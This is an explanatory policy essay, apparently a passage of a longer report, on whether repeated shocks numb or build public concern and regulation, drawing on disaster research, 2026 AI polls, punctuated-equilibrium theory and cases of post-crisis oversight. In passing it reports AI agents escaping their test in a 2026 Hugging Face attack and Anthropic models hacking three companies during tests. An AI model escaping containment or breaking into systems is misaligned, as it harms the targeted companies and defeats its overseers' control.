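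They admit other explanations. Founders may have remembered the flood but decided that daily access to water mattered more than a catastrophe once in several generations. There is also some sign that people learned over the centuries. Along the Vltava, where extreme floods recurred, settlements founded after later floods stood higher than those founded after earlier ones. But people were also moving into the hills for other reasons then, and some of the higher sites still lay within the flood zone.

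American homeowners have to renew their flood insurance every year, so the precaution lapses when their concern fades. A Czech village built on a hill stays there after its founders die, even if their grandchildren build beside the river.

### When the unusual becomes normal

A person can also stop reacting because their idea of normal has changed. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used more than two billion American Twitter posts to measure how often people mentioned the weather when temperatures were unusual for the place and time of year. If the same unusual temperatures came back year after year, people soon stopped remarking on them. On average, their sense of normal weather was based on the past two to eight years.

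Even after people stopped commenting on very hot or cold weather, it still made their posts gloomier. The posts don't show what people believed about the climate. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out that people form those beliefs from many sources, including their politics.

A moving baseline can hide steady growth. Suppose a hazard grows by one unit a year and people judge the present against the average of the past five years. The present will always look three units worse than normal, whether the hazard has grown by ten units or fifty. If the hazard instead doubles every year, its difference from the average also doubles, but it stays at about five times the average. People will then become more alarmed each year if they respond to the difference, but stay about equally alarmed if they respond to the ratio.

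If people judge AI as they judge weather, someone with a two-year baseline would compare an incident in December 2026 with events since late 2024, and ChatGPT's release would no longer be part of the comparison. But AI news may not work like weather, because people feel a heatwave directly, while most would hear about a break-in at a software company only if an editor decided to cover it.

### People who become more distressed

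The clearest evidence of sensitisation comes from *Association Between Repeated Exposure to Hurricanes and Mental Health*. Researchers surveyed a representative sample of Florida residents just before Hurricane Irma in 2017 and followed them through Hurricane Michael the next year. People with more exposure to the storms, whether in person or through the media, developed more mental health problems and had more trouble at work and in their social lives. Those with more post-traumatic stress symptoms after Irma also tended to have more after Michael. The researchers concluded that people had not got used to hurricanes.

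Some of this may reflect lasting differences between people, since an anxious person is likely to be distressed by both storms. Questioning people before the first storm reduces this problem but can't remove it. Other research has found the opposite. *Variability in the psychological impact of four waves of COVID-19* cites a long-term study in Israel in which people with more exposure to armed conflict had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

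Greater distress does not necessarily produce better preparation. *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior* reports repeated surveys of residents of Florida and Texas over about five years. On average, they did not think the future risk from tropical cyclones was increasing, and some thought it was falling. Few made their homes more resistant to storms or had flood insurance. Evidence from the same coast therefore suggests that repeated storms can heighten distress without changing beliefs about risk or leading to much preparation.

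Fear can still prompt people to act. *Identification of maladaptive behavioural patterns in response to extreme weather events* studied responses to Storm Vaia, which hit northern Italy in 2018, and found that more fearful people took more precautions, especially after the storm. About 90% of respondents said they had taken at least one precaution before the storm, but only 31% took any in the months afterwards. This drop exaggerates any loss of vigilance, because many of the precautions, such as securing loose objects, make little sense once a storm has passed.

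The Floridians were struggling at work, which is not a sign of vigilance. Repeated AI shocks might therefore make the public more anxious without making it more vigilant.

### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Two Quinnipiac University polls provide the best available comparison of American opinion before and after the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. In the second, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% thought the reverse. Quinnipiac describes this as little changed from its poll of 30 March.

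Concern on this question therefore held through the Mythos announcement, the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation, without rising much. If each shock had dulled people, concern should have faded.

The comparison is limited. It has only two readings, so it would miss a rise in concern in July that had faded by September. The question was also about daily life, which the break-in barely affected for most people. Someone could become much more worried about AI escaping human control and still expect it to be useful for writing emails.

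Quinnipiac also asked about that larger worry in September, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. When asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. These figures measure concern after the summer's shocks but don't show whether the shocks caused it.

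Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (8 October 2026) reports a second poll, from the autumn, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In it, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Comparing this poll with Quinnipiac's can't establish a trend, because the two asked different questions. The November poll about that month's technology outages can't establish one either, because it measured suspicion about the outages and not concern about AI.

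About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, so a change in overall concern could come from party politics as well as from events. People under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, even though the younger group grew up with this technology. That is weak evidence against the idea that familiarity dulls people, because the two generations differ in many other ways.

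Polls are a poor guide to what people will do. In Quinnipiac's survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 91% thought guardrails important. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing, and their views may not affect how they vote, as with disaster preparedness. Another shock could also barely raise a figure that is already 91%. Researchers would learn more by asking what people would give up for safer AI, or by counting letters to legislators and votes cast because of the issue.

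### What makes the difference

These studies don't support a general rule that people grow numb to repeated danger. They do suggest when numbness is likely, and how an event is described seems to matter a great deal. The Hugging Face attack can accurately be described as a resilient near miss, by focusing on how the company contained it, or as a vulnerable one, by focusing on how the agents got out of their test. If the hurricane experiments carry over, people who hear only the description that focuses on containment will be less careful than people who never heard of the attack.

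Being hit directly by a shock seems to strengthen people's response, but not in proportion to the damage. Flooded communities bought about three times as much extra insurance as communities that only saw the floods on television, but Gallagher found the same response to expensive floods as to cheap ones. Most AI shocks so far have directly hit very few people, and the public has mainly watched.

Ordinary citizens, however, have had to do almost nothing in response to AI shocks. They have not had to evacuate or buy anything, so they have little to be tired of. Security staff, by contrast, have been installing fixes at a record pace. If fatigue sets in, it will probably appear among them first, and a national opinion poll would not detect it.

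The time between shocks matters because some kinds of dulling take longer than others. Flood insurance coverage took three to nine years to fall back, and the Czech settlers took a generation to forget. Recent AI shocks have come about two months apart, which leaves little time for forgetting. But close spacing gives people more chances to get used to alarming news, and it gives those who have to respond less time to recover. A long quiet period would ease both problems but give people time to forget.

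It also matters whether people are right to see an escape as a sign of strength. In the experiments, the researchers wrote the near misses so that only luck had prevented a disaster, so any relief was mistaken. Real incidents usually involve both luck and strength. Hugging Face's detection of its intruder is less reassuring if it depended on someone happening to look at the right screen. Investigators can separate luck from strength by establishing what stopped the attack and what would have happened if that had failed. Publishing the second finding along with the first would also give the public the kind of near-miss account that makes people more careful.

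## Do moderate shocks add up, or does policy wait for a large one?

Americans stayed worried about AI through the shocks of 2026, but Congress had passed very few laws about it. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed one enacted statute at the start of August, almost four years after ChatGPT's release. That statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, but it does not cover AI agents that break into companies.

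The earlier shocks may have had no lasting effect on Congress, so that only a much larger one will make it act, or they may have added to pressure that had not yet produced a law. How hard to work after a moderate shock depends on which is true. If pressure builds up, even a failed bill may help the next one. Otherwise, it makes more sense to save money and goodwill for a disaster.

### Why policy stays still and then jumps

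The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the best-known theory of this pattern in their 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology to describe policy that barely changes for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. Baumgartner says in a recorded talk that they studied periods of 40 or 50 years to find out why some policies stay stable for generations.

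Their explanation begins with legislators, who can seriously consider only a few subjects at a time and leave the rest to small policy communities of officials, specialist committees, companies and experts. People in such a community deal with one another for years and usually agree on what their subject is about. They respond to complaints with small adjustments. If they all think of AI as a race with China, for instance, a complaint about safety sounds to them like a proposal to lose the race.

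Sometimes an event or a campaign brings in outsiders who see the subject differently. Press coverage prompts legislators to discuss it, which leads to more coverage. The old community loses control, and a policy that had hardly changed in decades can change within months.

Baumgartner and Jones also emphasise institutional friction, meaning everything that makes a decision hard to reach. An American bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and normally the president's signature. In September 2026, senators from both parties were pressing for AI legislation. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess, and President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

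Institutional friction stops most proposals but leaves the problems in place. The problems accumulate until the gap between policy and reality is too wide to ignore, and legislators must then correct years of neglect at once. Earthquakes follow a similar pattern. Friction holds the rock along a fault in place while the plates move a few centimetres a year, until the fault slips and makes up decades of movement in under a minute.

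### What budgets show

Budgets provide a way to test this theory because governments record them in numbers every year. If a government responded to every problem in proportion to its size, each year's change in spending would be the sum of many small, mostly unrelated responses, and such sums tend to follow the bell-shaped normal curve. With friction, the government ignores most small problems, which produces more tiny changes than the normal curve predicts. Its delayed corrections produce more huge changes, and medium-sized ones become rarer.

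Kurtosis measures how strongly a set of changes is dominated by extremes:

kurtosis = average of (change − mean)⁴ ÷ (average of (change − mean)²)²

Fourth powers grow so fast that a few extreme values largely determine the kurtosis. For example, over 100 years, one agency might have its budget raised by 7% in half of the years and cut by 7% in the other half. Another might have no change in 98 years, a 50% increase in one year and a 50% cut in another. The variance of the budget changes, which is their average squared distance from the mean, is almost identical for the two agencies. But the kurtosis is 1 for the first agency and 50 for the second, compared with 3 for a normal curve.

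*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones et al., 2009) compared budget changes in many Western democracies. Most changes were tiny and a few were huge, in both presidential and parliamentary systems. Local governments showed a milder form of the same pattern. The paper concludes that budget changes follow a power function, in which frequency falls by the same factor each time size doubles. If changes of 20% are a quarter as common as changes of 10%, changes of 40% are a quarter as common as changes of 20%. Under a normal curve, large changes become rare much faster.

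The exact form of the distribution of policy changes is less certain than it once seemed. Researchers often look for a power function by plotting size against frequency on logarithmic scales and checking for a straight line. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, warn that such plots can mislead. Jones was helping to question a claim he had made himself. The broader finding of many tiny changes and a few huge ones does not depend on that curve.

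Extreme budget changes don't by themselves prove that pressure accumulates, because they could also occur if most problems were small, a few were enormous, and governments responded to each in proportion. Comparisons between institutions help to separate these explanations. Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) found that within each country they studied, kurtosis, which measures the weight of extreme changes, was higher in institutions where decisions were harder to reach. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner) ordered records of policymaking by how much friction lay between the public's priorities and the final policy, and found that friction accounted for most of the pattern. Institutions in the same country face the same wars and recessions, so the size of the shocks can't easily explain why some institutions change more abruptly than others.

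Critics have a good case that punctuated equilibrium describes the pattern of policy change much better than it predicts the timing. A forecaster can learn from budget data that large changes are more common than a normal curve implies, but not which year will bring one. A major AI law passed by Congress in 2027 would fit the theory as well as one passed in 2035. Some ignored problems also stay ignored, so a quiet year is not necessarily evidence that pressure is building.

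### When small shocks can add up

A simple formula shows what accumulation would require. The formula and its numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured these quantities for AI. Let P(n) be the political pressure just after shock number n:

P(n) = d × P(n−1) + s(n)

Here s(n) is the force of the new shock, and d is the share of earlier pressure that remains when that shock arrives. Pressure starts at zero, and policy changes if it reaches 3.

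| Shock | Half the pressure survives (d = 0.5), equal shocks | Four-fifths survives (d = 0.8), equal shocks | Four-fifths survives (d = 0.8), each shock has 0.8 times the force of the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.44 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 2.95 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 3.36 (policy changes) | 2.05 |
| 6 | 1.97 | – | 1.97 |

If half the pressure survives between shocks of force 1, the total approaches 2 but never reaches it, so policy never changes, however many shocks arrive. If four-fifths survives, policy changes at the fifth shock. That shock is no larger than the first, so anyone who looked at it alone would struggle to explain why policy changed. In general, pressure from equal shocks of force s levels off at s/(1 − d), where d is the share that survives each gap. For shocks of force 1, policy eventually changes only if more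 than two-thirds of the pressure survives each gap.

Habituation can prevent the policy change even when memories are long. If each shock has 80% of the force of the last, pressure peaks near 2.05 and then declines. Policy also never changes if each shock has 90% of the force of the last. At 95%, policy changes one shock later than it would without habituation.

The spacing of shocks matters because d depends on how long people have had to forget the last one. If pressure halves every six months, about 79% of it remains after two months and only 5% after 26 months. At that rate, equal shocks would have to arrive less than about three and a half months apart to change policy. Recent AI shocks have come about that quickly, but nearly all the pressure would have faded during the long gap after ChatGPT's release.

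Policy may still wait for a large shock, but earlier moderate shocks can reduce how large it must be, even if they never reach the threshold themselves. In the case where half the pressure survives, about 1 unit eventually remains just before each new shock. A shock of force 2 would then be enough to change policy, whereas it would take a shock of force 3 if no pressure remained.

The formula leaves out a lot. For example, it treats the threshold as fixed, but in practice a hostile president can raise it and a well-drafted bill can lower it.

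### Which disasters move legislators

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland used news coverage and congressional testimony to study the politics that follow earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests greater harm to come. The harm also falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event almost simultaneously, which leaves the affected industry little time to prepare its side of the story.

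Birkland found that Congress discussed earthquakes and hurricanes differently. After an earthquake, an organised community of seismologists and engineers argued for research and safer buildings. No comparable group worked on hurricanes when he studied them, so legislators mostly discussed relief.

Two organised sides opposed each other over oil spill policy. Congress had been deadlocked over spill legislation for about 14 years when the tanker Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Alaska in 1989. The tanker spilled 10 million gallons of crude oil, and pictures of oil-soaked birds left the industry with few good arguments. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

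The nuclear industry also had determined opponents at the time of Three Mile Island, but nobody could photograph the damage in the same way. Opponents could describe the accident as a narrow escape, and supporters could reply that the public had come to almost no harm. People can argue the same way about the Hugging Face attack. If Birkland's comparison applies to AI, such an event will attract attention, but both sides will still be able to defend their positions.

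Birkland's later work on aviation security gives some support to the idea that moderate shocks add up. He argued that much of what Congress adopted after the attacks of September 2001 drew on experience from the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 and the 1996 loss of TWA Flight 800, which investigators eventually attributed to a fuel-tank explosion, not a bomb. The earlier disasters had produced ideas and some legislation, but the biggest changes came only after a far larger one.

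The amount of harm a shock does is a poor predictor of the policy response, judging by the cases in AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023). The Three Mile Island accident reinforced safety rules although it did little harm. Covid-19 killed millions, but the suspicion that it came from a laboratory had led to no significant policy change by 2023. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports a similar point from Simon MacDougall, a privacy and AI strategist, who said at a June 2026 conference that timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine all matter.

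Medical research provides AI Impacts' most suggestive example of accumulation. In 1964 Americans learned that researchers in New York had injected elderly patients with live cancer cells without their consent. Congress held hearings, and more research hospitals set up review committees. The public learned in 1971 that researchers at Willowbrook had deliberately infected children with hepatitis, and in 1972 that researchers in the Tuskegee study had left hundreds of Black men with untreated syphilis for decades. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required review boards at federally funded institutions. Tuskegee alone might have been appalling enough to produce the law, so the sequence is consistent with accumulation but can't establish it.

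### Why Jacob Coxon's resignation was different

Warnings from AI researchers offer a more controlled comparison, because the basic message has changed so little. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least five notable departures or mass statements over safety since 2023:

| Date | Warning | Reported reach on X |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaves Google to speak freely about AI risk | None given |
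| May 2024 | Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever leave OpenAI | 6.1 million views of Leike's post |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic's safeguards team | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies sign a petition on pacing AI development | None given |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic | More than 100 million views within days |

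The counts cover different periods, but that can't explain such a large gap. Seniority can't explain it either, since Hinton has a Nobel Prize and Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, while Coxon was 27.

The political response was also unusual. By 14 September, Senate negotiators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary send in government auditors and demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable precautions (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). Rozen had reported a few days earlier that the reaction was broader than after previous staff warnings and included lawmakers who seldom spoke forcefully about AI. But Coxon changed only what people in Washington discussed, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

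Accumulated pressure is a plausible explanation because legislators were already at work. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists several bills from the days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, including one to create a testing framework for advanced models and Representative Ted Lieu's "kill switch" proposal. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests. Less than two weeks later, Representative Greg Casar led 21 members of Congress in demanding more information, according to a release from his office, *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026). On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligent AI (Hajdari, 2026, *A gamble with our lives*).

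The Senate negotiations had also begun before the resignation. According to Rozen, Senator John Thune said more than a month before it that his work on the bill had already taken "quite a while". Whitford (2026), in *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*, reported that Senator Amy Klobuchar planned to advance the bill straight after the August recess. The two senators had introduced an earlier AI bill together in 2023, according to GZERO Media's *Senators push bipartisan AI bill for increased transparency, accountability* (2023). LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a claim by people familiar with the talks that Coxon had largely motivated the bill. Coxon may have made the senators' work more urgent, but can't be the only reason for it.

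Some of those pressing for action explicitly added the shocks together. In a letter of 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked senators to consider the summer's AI incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts "taken together" (ARI, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote that recent incidents had removed lingering doubts about what AI agents could do. Shocks add up only if people combine them in this way, though advocates have an obvious interest in presenting separate events as a pattern.

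Better timing is another possible explanation. Lichtenberg points to the backlash against data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. Data centres were hardly a political issue when Hinton left Google, but in February and March 2026 a majority of Americans came to oppose them. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, moved to pause or restrict construction. By September, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried about rising electricity rates. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream had shifted. People who worry about their electricity bills may be readier to believe bad news about the companies responsible, even if they aren't worried about extinction.

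The congressional elections were also about two months away, which gave politicians a reason to comment on whatever voters were reading but little time to legislate. Eight days after Coxon resigned, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of congressional action before the elections was "essentially shut".

Coxon was also unusually credible. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had no shares that could gain value if he exaggerated the power of Anthropic's technology. Support from colleagues who stayed made him harder to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, publicly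 said Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Two more Anthropic safety researchers backed his account.

Coxon may have reached so many people largely by luck. Lichtenberg describes the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Something as trivial as which accounts share a post first can start one. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show that he had better evidence than Sharma or Hinton.

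The July petition is the hardest case for either accumulation or timing to explain. Its signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, and it appeared a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, when most Americans already opposed data centres. Yet it had far less effect than Coxon's resignation six weeks later. More incidents came to light in between, which is some evidence for accumulation, but the two warnings also said different things. The petition asked the government to support tools for pacing AI development and did not call for a pause, while Coxon accused two named companies of gambling with people's lives.

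The pressure formula can be made to fit these events too easily, because the result largely depends on which events are counted as shocks. Suppose each of the five warnings has a force of 1 and pressure halves every six months. Pressure then rises steeply, from about 1.1 after Sharma's resignation to 1.6 after the petition and 2.4 after Coxon's resignation, but stays below 3. If the Mythos announcement and the Hugging Face attack also count as shocks of force 1, pressure passes 3 at the end of July, before Coxon had said anything.

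The accumulation of shocks explains legislators' preparations better than it explains the timing of their reaction. Earlier shocks had given them bills to revive and incidents to cite, but a petition with a thousand more names hadn't produced the same reaction. Even the most striking change of heart, Ted Cruz's, had roots in an older policy. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reports that in 2025 the Senate voted almost unanimously to kill a Cruz provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. In September 2026 Cruz called the danger "scary as hell" and was helping to negotiate the Senate bill, a draft of which would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

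## Does oversight adopted after a shock last?

Some people think oversight ratchets upward after shocks, and others think it surges and then recedes. Both groups expect it to grow in the first year or two after a shock, but they disagree about how much will be left ten years later. Testing these views requires looking at the law, staff, money and enforcement that remain after attention to the shock has faded.

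These four measures can move in different directions. UCLA Anderson Review reports that as American states passed new gun restrictions, more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states adopted resolutions opposing their enforcement. Bank regulators sometimes impose new demands through enforcement actions without changing their regulations. An agency's budget can stay level for a decade while the industry it inspects doubles in size. A researcher who uses only one measure may therefore conclude that oversight ratchets up, when another measure would show it rising and falling.

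### Spending after wars and depressions

Economists have mostly tested the ratchet with money, because governments have kept accounts for a long time. They start from Peacock and Wiseman's displacement effect, in which an upheaval moves public spending to a higher plateau, and look for a structural break, a date at which the relationship between spending and national income changes. A common test fits one equation to the whole period, then separate equations to the years before and after the suspected break:

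F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) ÷ k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) ÷ (n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors from the single equation, S₁ and S₂ are the sums from the two separate equations, k is the number of coefficients in each equation, and n is the number of years. A large F means that chance is unlikely to explain how much better two equations fit than one.

The results are mixed. *Measuring the Effect of Structural Change on Long-Term Public Expenditure Growth* compares American spending in 1929–1945 with 1946–1981 and finds a significant difference, which is consistent with the displacement effect. But the earlier period contains both the Depression and the Second World War, and the test can't show which of them mattered. Henry and Olekalns find only partial support for the effect in British data going back to 1836. Gallegati and Tamberi find displacement before the Second World War, but attribute later growth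 to a change in the economic role of the state.

The effect seems real for some very large shocks and hard to find elsewhere. World wars are a poor guide to moderate shocks, and a new safety inspectorate would be hard to detect in a government's total spending.

### A century of banking rules

The law professor Roberta Romano tested the ratchet in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (2024) by counting binding words and phrases, such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited", in 25 important American banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. She classed ten of the laws as crisis-driven because Congress passed them during a financial crisis or within two years of its end. Those ten contained an average of 1,220 binding words and phrases, compared with 339 for the other 15.

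Federal banking regulations contained 363 such words when the Depression began and 29,288 when the financial crisis began in 2007, an eighty-fold increase. The count fell noticeably in the late 1990s, when Congress was loosening the rules, but passed its previous peak within three years of the low. Romano concludes that the record contradicts John Coffee's sine curve, in which regulation rises after a crisis and then falls.

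Her figures support the ratchet better than the idea that crises drive it. The count grew by about 12% a year around the Depression and 11% around the 2007 crisis, but by only 2.4% around the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Yet more banks failed in the savings and loan crisis than in the 2007 crisis, and Congress passed more laws than in the other two crises combined. Between 1961 and 1976, the count grew by about 10% a year, with no banking crisis and only one important banking law.

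Counting words also misses much of what Coffee was describing, because an unenforced regulation can contain as many "musts" as an enforced one. McDonnell (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, had already objected that Romano overlooks a quieter kind of deregulation, in which regulators leave new financial products unregulated. Romano's data also stop in 2015, three years before Congress loosened the rules it had adopted after the last crisis.

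### Tankers after the Erika and the Prestige

On 12 December 1999 the tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The United States had required new tankers to have double hulls since the Exxon Valdez spill, and European officials worried that the old single-hulled ships would end up in European waters. By mid-2002 the European Union had tightened port inspections, set a timetable for phasing out single-hulled tankers, and founded the European Maritime Safety Agency.

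That November the Prestige, another single-hulled tanker, sank off north-western Spain and spilled around three times as much oil. The EU moved the deadline for phasing out most single-hulled tankers from 2015 to 2010 and almost immediately banned them from carrying the heaviest oils to its ports. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping body, adopted similar limits worldwide in December 2003.

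The second shock came less than three years after the first, while the EU was still working to tighten the rules. But the EU kept strengthening them after public attention had moved elsewhere, passing a third set of laws in 2009 and revising its inspection rules again in 2024.

Staffing and funding also held up fairly well. The agency had a little over 200 posts by 2012. Its budget for responding to pollution was €154 million for 2007–2013 and €160.5 million for the next seven years, a small cut after inflation.

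Enforcement is harder to interpret. Before the Erika sank, each country was supposed to inspect a quarter of the ships that called at its ports. France fell short in 1999 and 2000, and the European Court of Justice ruled against it in 2004. Since 2011, inspectors have aimed to cover every ship, visiting the riskiest about twice a year and the safest every two or three years. Total inspections in the region fell from about 24,000 in 2010 to about 19,000 in 2011 because inspectors boarded safer ships less often, so the fall is not evidence that enforcement weakened.

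### Banks after 2008

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 was 848 pages long and required about 400 further regulations. Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* notes that regulators had missed 104 of their deadlines by the first anniversary. The delays gave banks time to lobby over the details, as Coffee would expect.

Many of the new requirements took hold anyway. The largest banks' common equity, the money that absorbs losses first, rose from about 5% of their risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12% by 2016, and was still at least that high in 2024.

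In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for automatic closer supervision of banks to $250 billion, and the Federal Reserve loosened its own rules the following year. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. In its review of the failure, the Fed blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that the changes had weakened standards and made supervisors less assertive. From 2016 to 2022, the Fed's supervisory staff fell by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

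The failure was a moderate shock, but it did not lead to a lasting increase in oversight. Regulators proposed higher capital requirements for large banks that July, but the industry fought the plan, and regulators had not adopted it by the end of 2025. In November 2025 they loosened a separate limit on the biggest banks' borrowing.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created by Dodd-Frank, has kept its legal powers but lost much of its capacity. Congress had let the bureau draw its budget from the Federal Reserve so that legislators couldn't withhold its funding each year. McDonnell warned in 2013 that weakening this independence would be a mistake. In 2025 Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by nearly half, and its new leadership dropped many enforcement cases and tried to dismiss most of its roughly 1,700 staff, until courts intervened.

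### Drilling after Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico, and oil flowed from the well for 87 days. A single agency had been leasing the seabed, collecting the revenue and enforcing safety rules. The Interior Department split up the agency and gave safety enforcement to a new bureau.

Congress passed no general offshore safety law in response, so most of the new oversight consisted of regulations that the department wrote and could later change. The department issued its main rule on preventing blowouts in April 2016, six years after the disaster. In May 2019, under a new administration, it revised about a fifth of the rule's 342 provisions. The next administration restored some of the protections in August 2023.

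The number of offshore inspectors rose from about 55 to about 90 within a few years, and Congress raised inspection fees for drilling companies. The safety bureau's budget then stayed at roughly $200 million a year for much of the decade, so it shrank after inflation. More staff didn't guarantee better enforcement. In 2016 the GAO found that the bureau was still relying on investigation and enforcement policies from before the disaster.

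The retreat extended to the reorganisation itself in July 2026, when the Interior Department merged its offshore leasing and safety bureaus. Democrats and environmentalists said this reversed key reforms made after the disaster (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). A few days earlier, senior lawmakers had asked for an investigation because they thought the merger could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

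In August the merged agency, the Marine Minerals Administration, proposed changes to a rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The department describes the proposal as a modernisation that keeps strong safety oversight (Oil & Gas Online, *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*). Anchondo (2026) reports in *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements* that this was the second attempt by a Trump administration to ease the rule. The merger is too recent for anyone to know whether inspections will suffer, and a single agency could in principle inspect as strictly as two.

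### Letters about stolen data

In April 2002 an intruder got into a payroll database holding the details of about 265,000 California state employees. That year California became the first state to require organisations to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. The law probably passed more easily because legislators were among the victims of the breach. It took effect in July 2003.

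The effect of California's notification law became obvious in February 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint admitted that it had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. It first notified only about 35,000 Californians, because no other state required notification. People elsewhere were annoyed, and ChoicePoint eventually notified about 163,000 people. More than 20 states passed notification laws that year. Alabama and South Dakota were the last of the 50 states to do so, in 2018.

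Congress never passed a general federal version. Businesses wanted a single national standard to replace the state laws, while consumer groups and state attorneys general feared it would be weaker than the strongest state laws. Meanwhile, the states kept expanding their laws to cover medical records, passwords and fingerprints. Since January 2026, California has required most notices within 30 days.

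Breach notification laws need very few officials. Companies pay for the notification letters, and attorneys general can use existing staff to sue companies that fail to send them. The benefit is also modest. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%. Laws that require little and cost the government almost nothing are easier to keep than more demanding ones, so it is unfair to compare how long the two kinds last.

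| Case | Law in force | Staff | Money | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ship safety | Kept, and tightened in 2009 and 2024 | A little over 200 posts at the new agency by 2012 | Slightly down after inflation | Fewer inspections, aimed at riskier ships |
| US bank rules | Mostly kept, but loosened in 2018 | Fed supervisors down 3% from 2016 to 2022 | Consumer bureau's limit nearly halved in 2025 | Less assertive |
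| US offshore drilling | Loosened in 2019, partly restored in 2023 | Inspectors up by more than half within a few years | Roughly level, so down after inflation | Old weaknesses still present in 2016 |
| Data-breach notices | Kept and widened in all 50 states | Almost none needed | Companies pay | Left to state attorneys general |

The written law held up best. Even in the drilling case, the 2019 revision left about four-fifths of the provisions unchanged. People who believe in a ratchet usually cite the written law, while the American banking and drilling agencies are better evidence for those who believe in a cycle, so the two sides are partly arguing about different measures.

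### When a shock loosens the rules

All four measures show how much oversight remains, but a shock can also push policy away from oversight. *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) compares gun legislation in American states that had just had a mass shooting with legislation in states that hadn't, using more than 20,000 bills and about 3,200 enacted laws from 1989 to 2014.

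One mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in a state by about 15% over the following year. Per death, mass shootings had about 66 times as much effect on the number of bills as other gun homicides did, so legislators were reacting to the kind of event far more than to the number of deaths.

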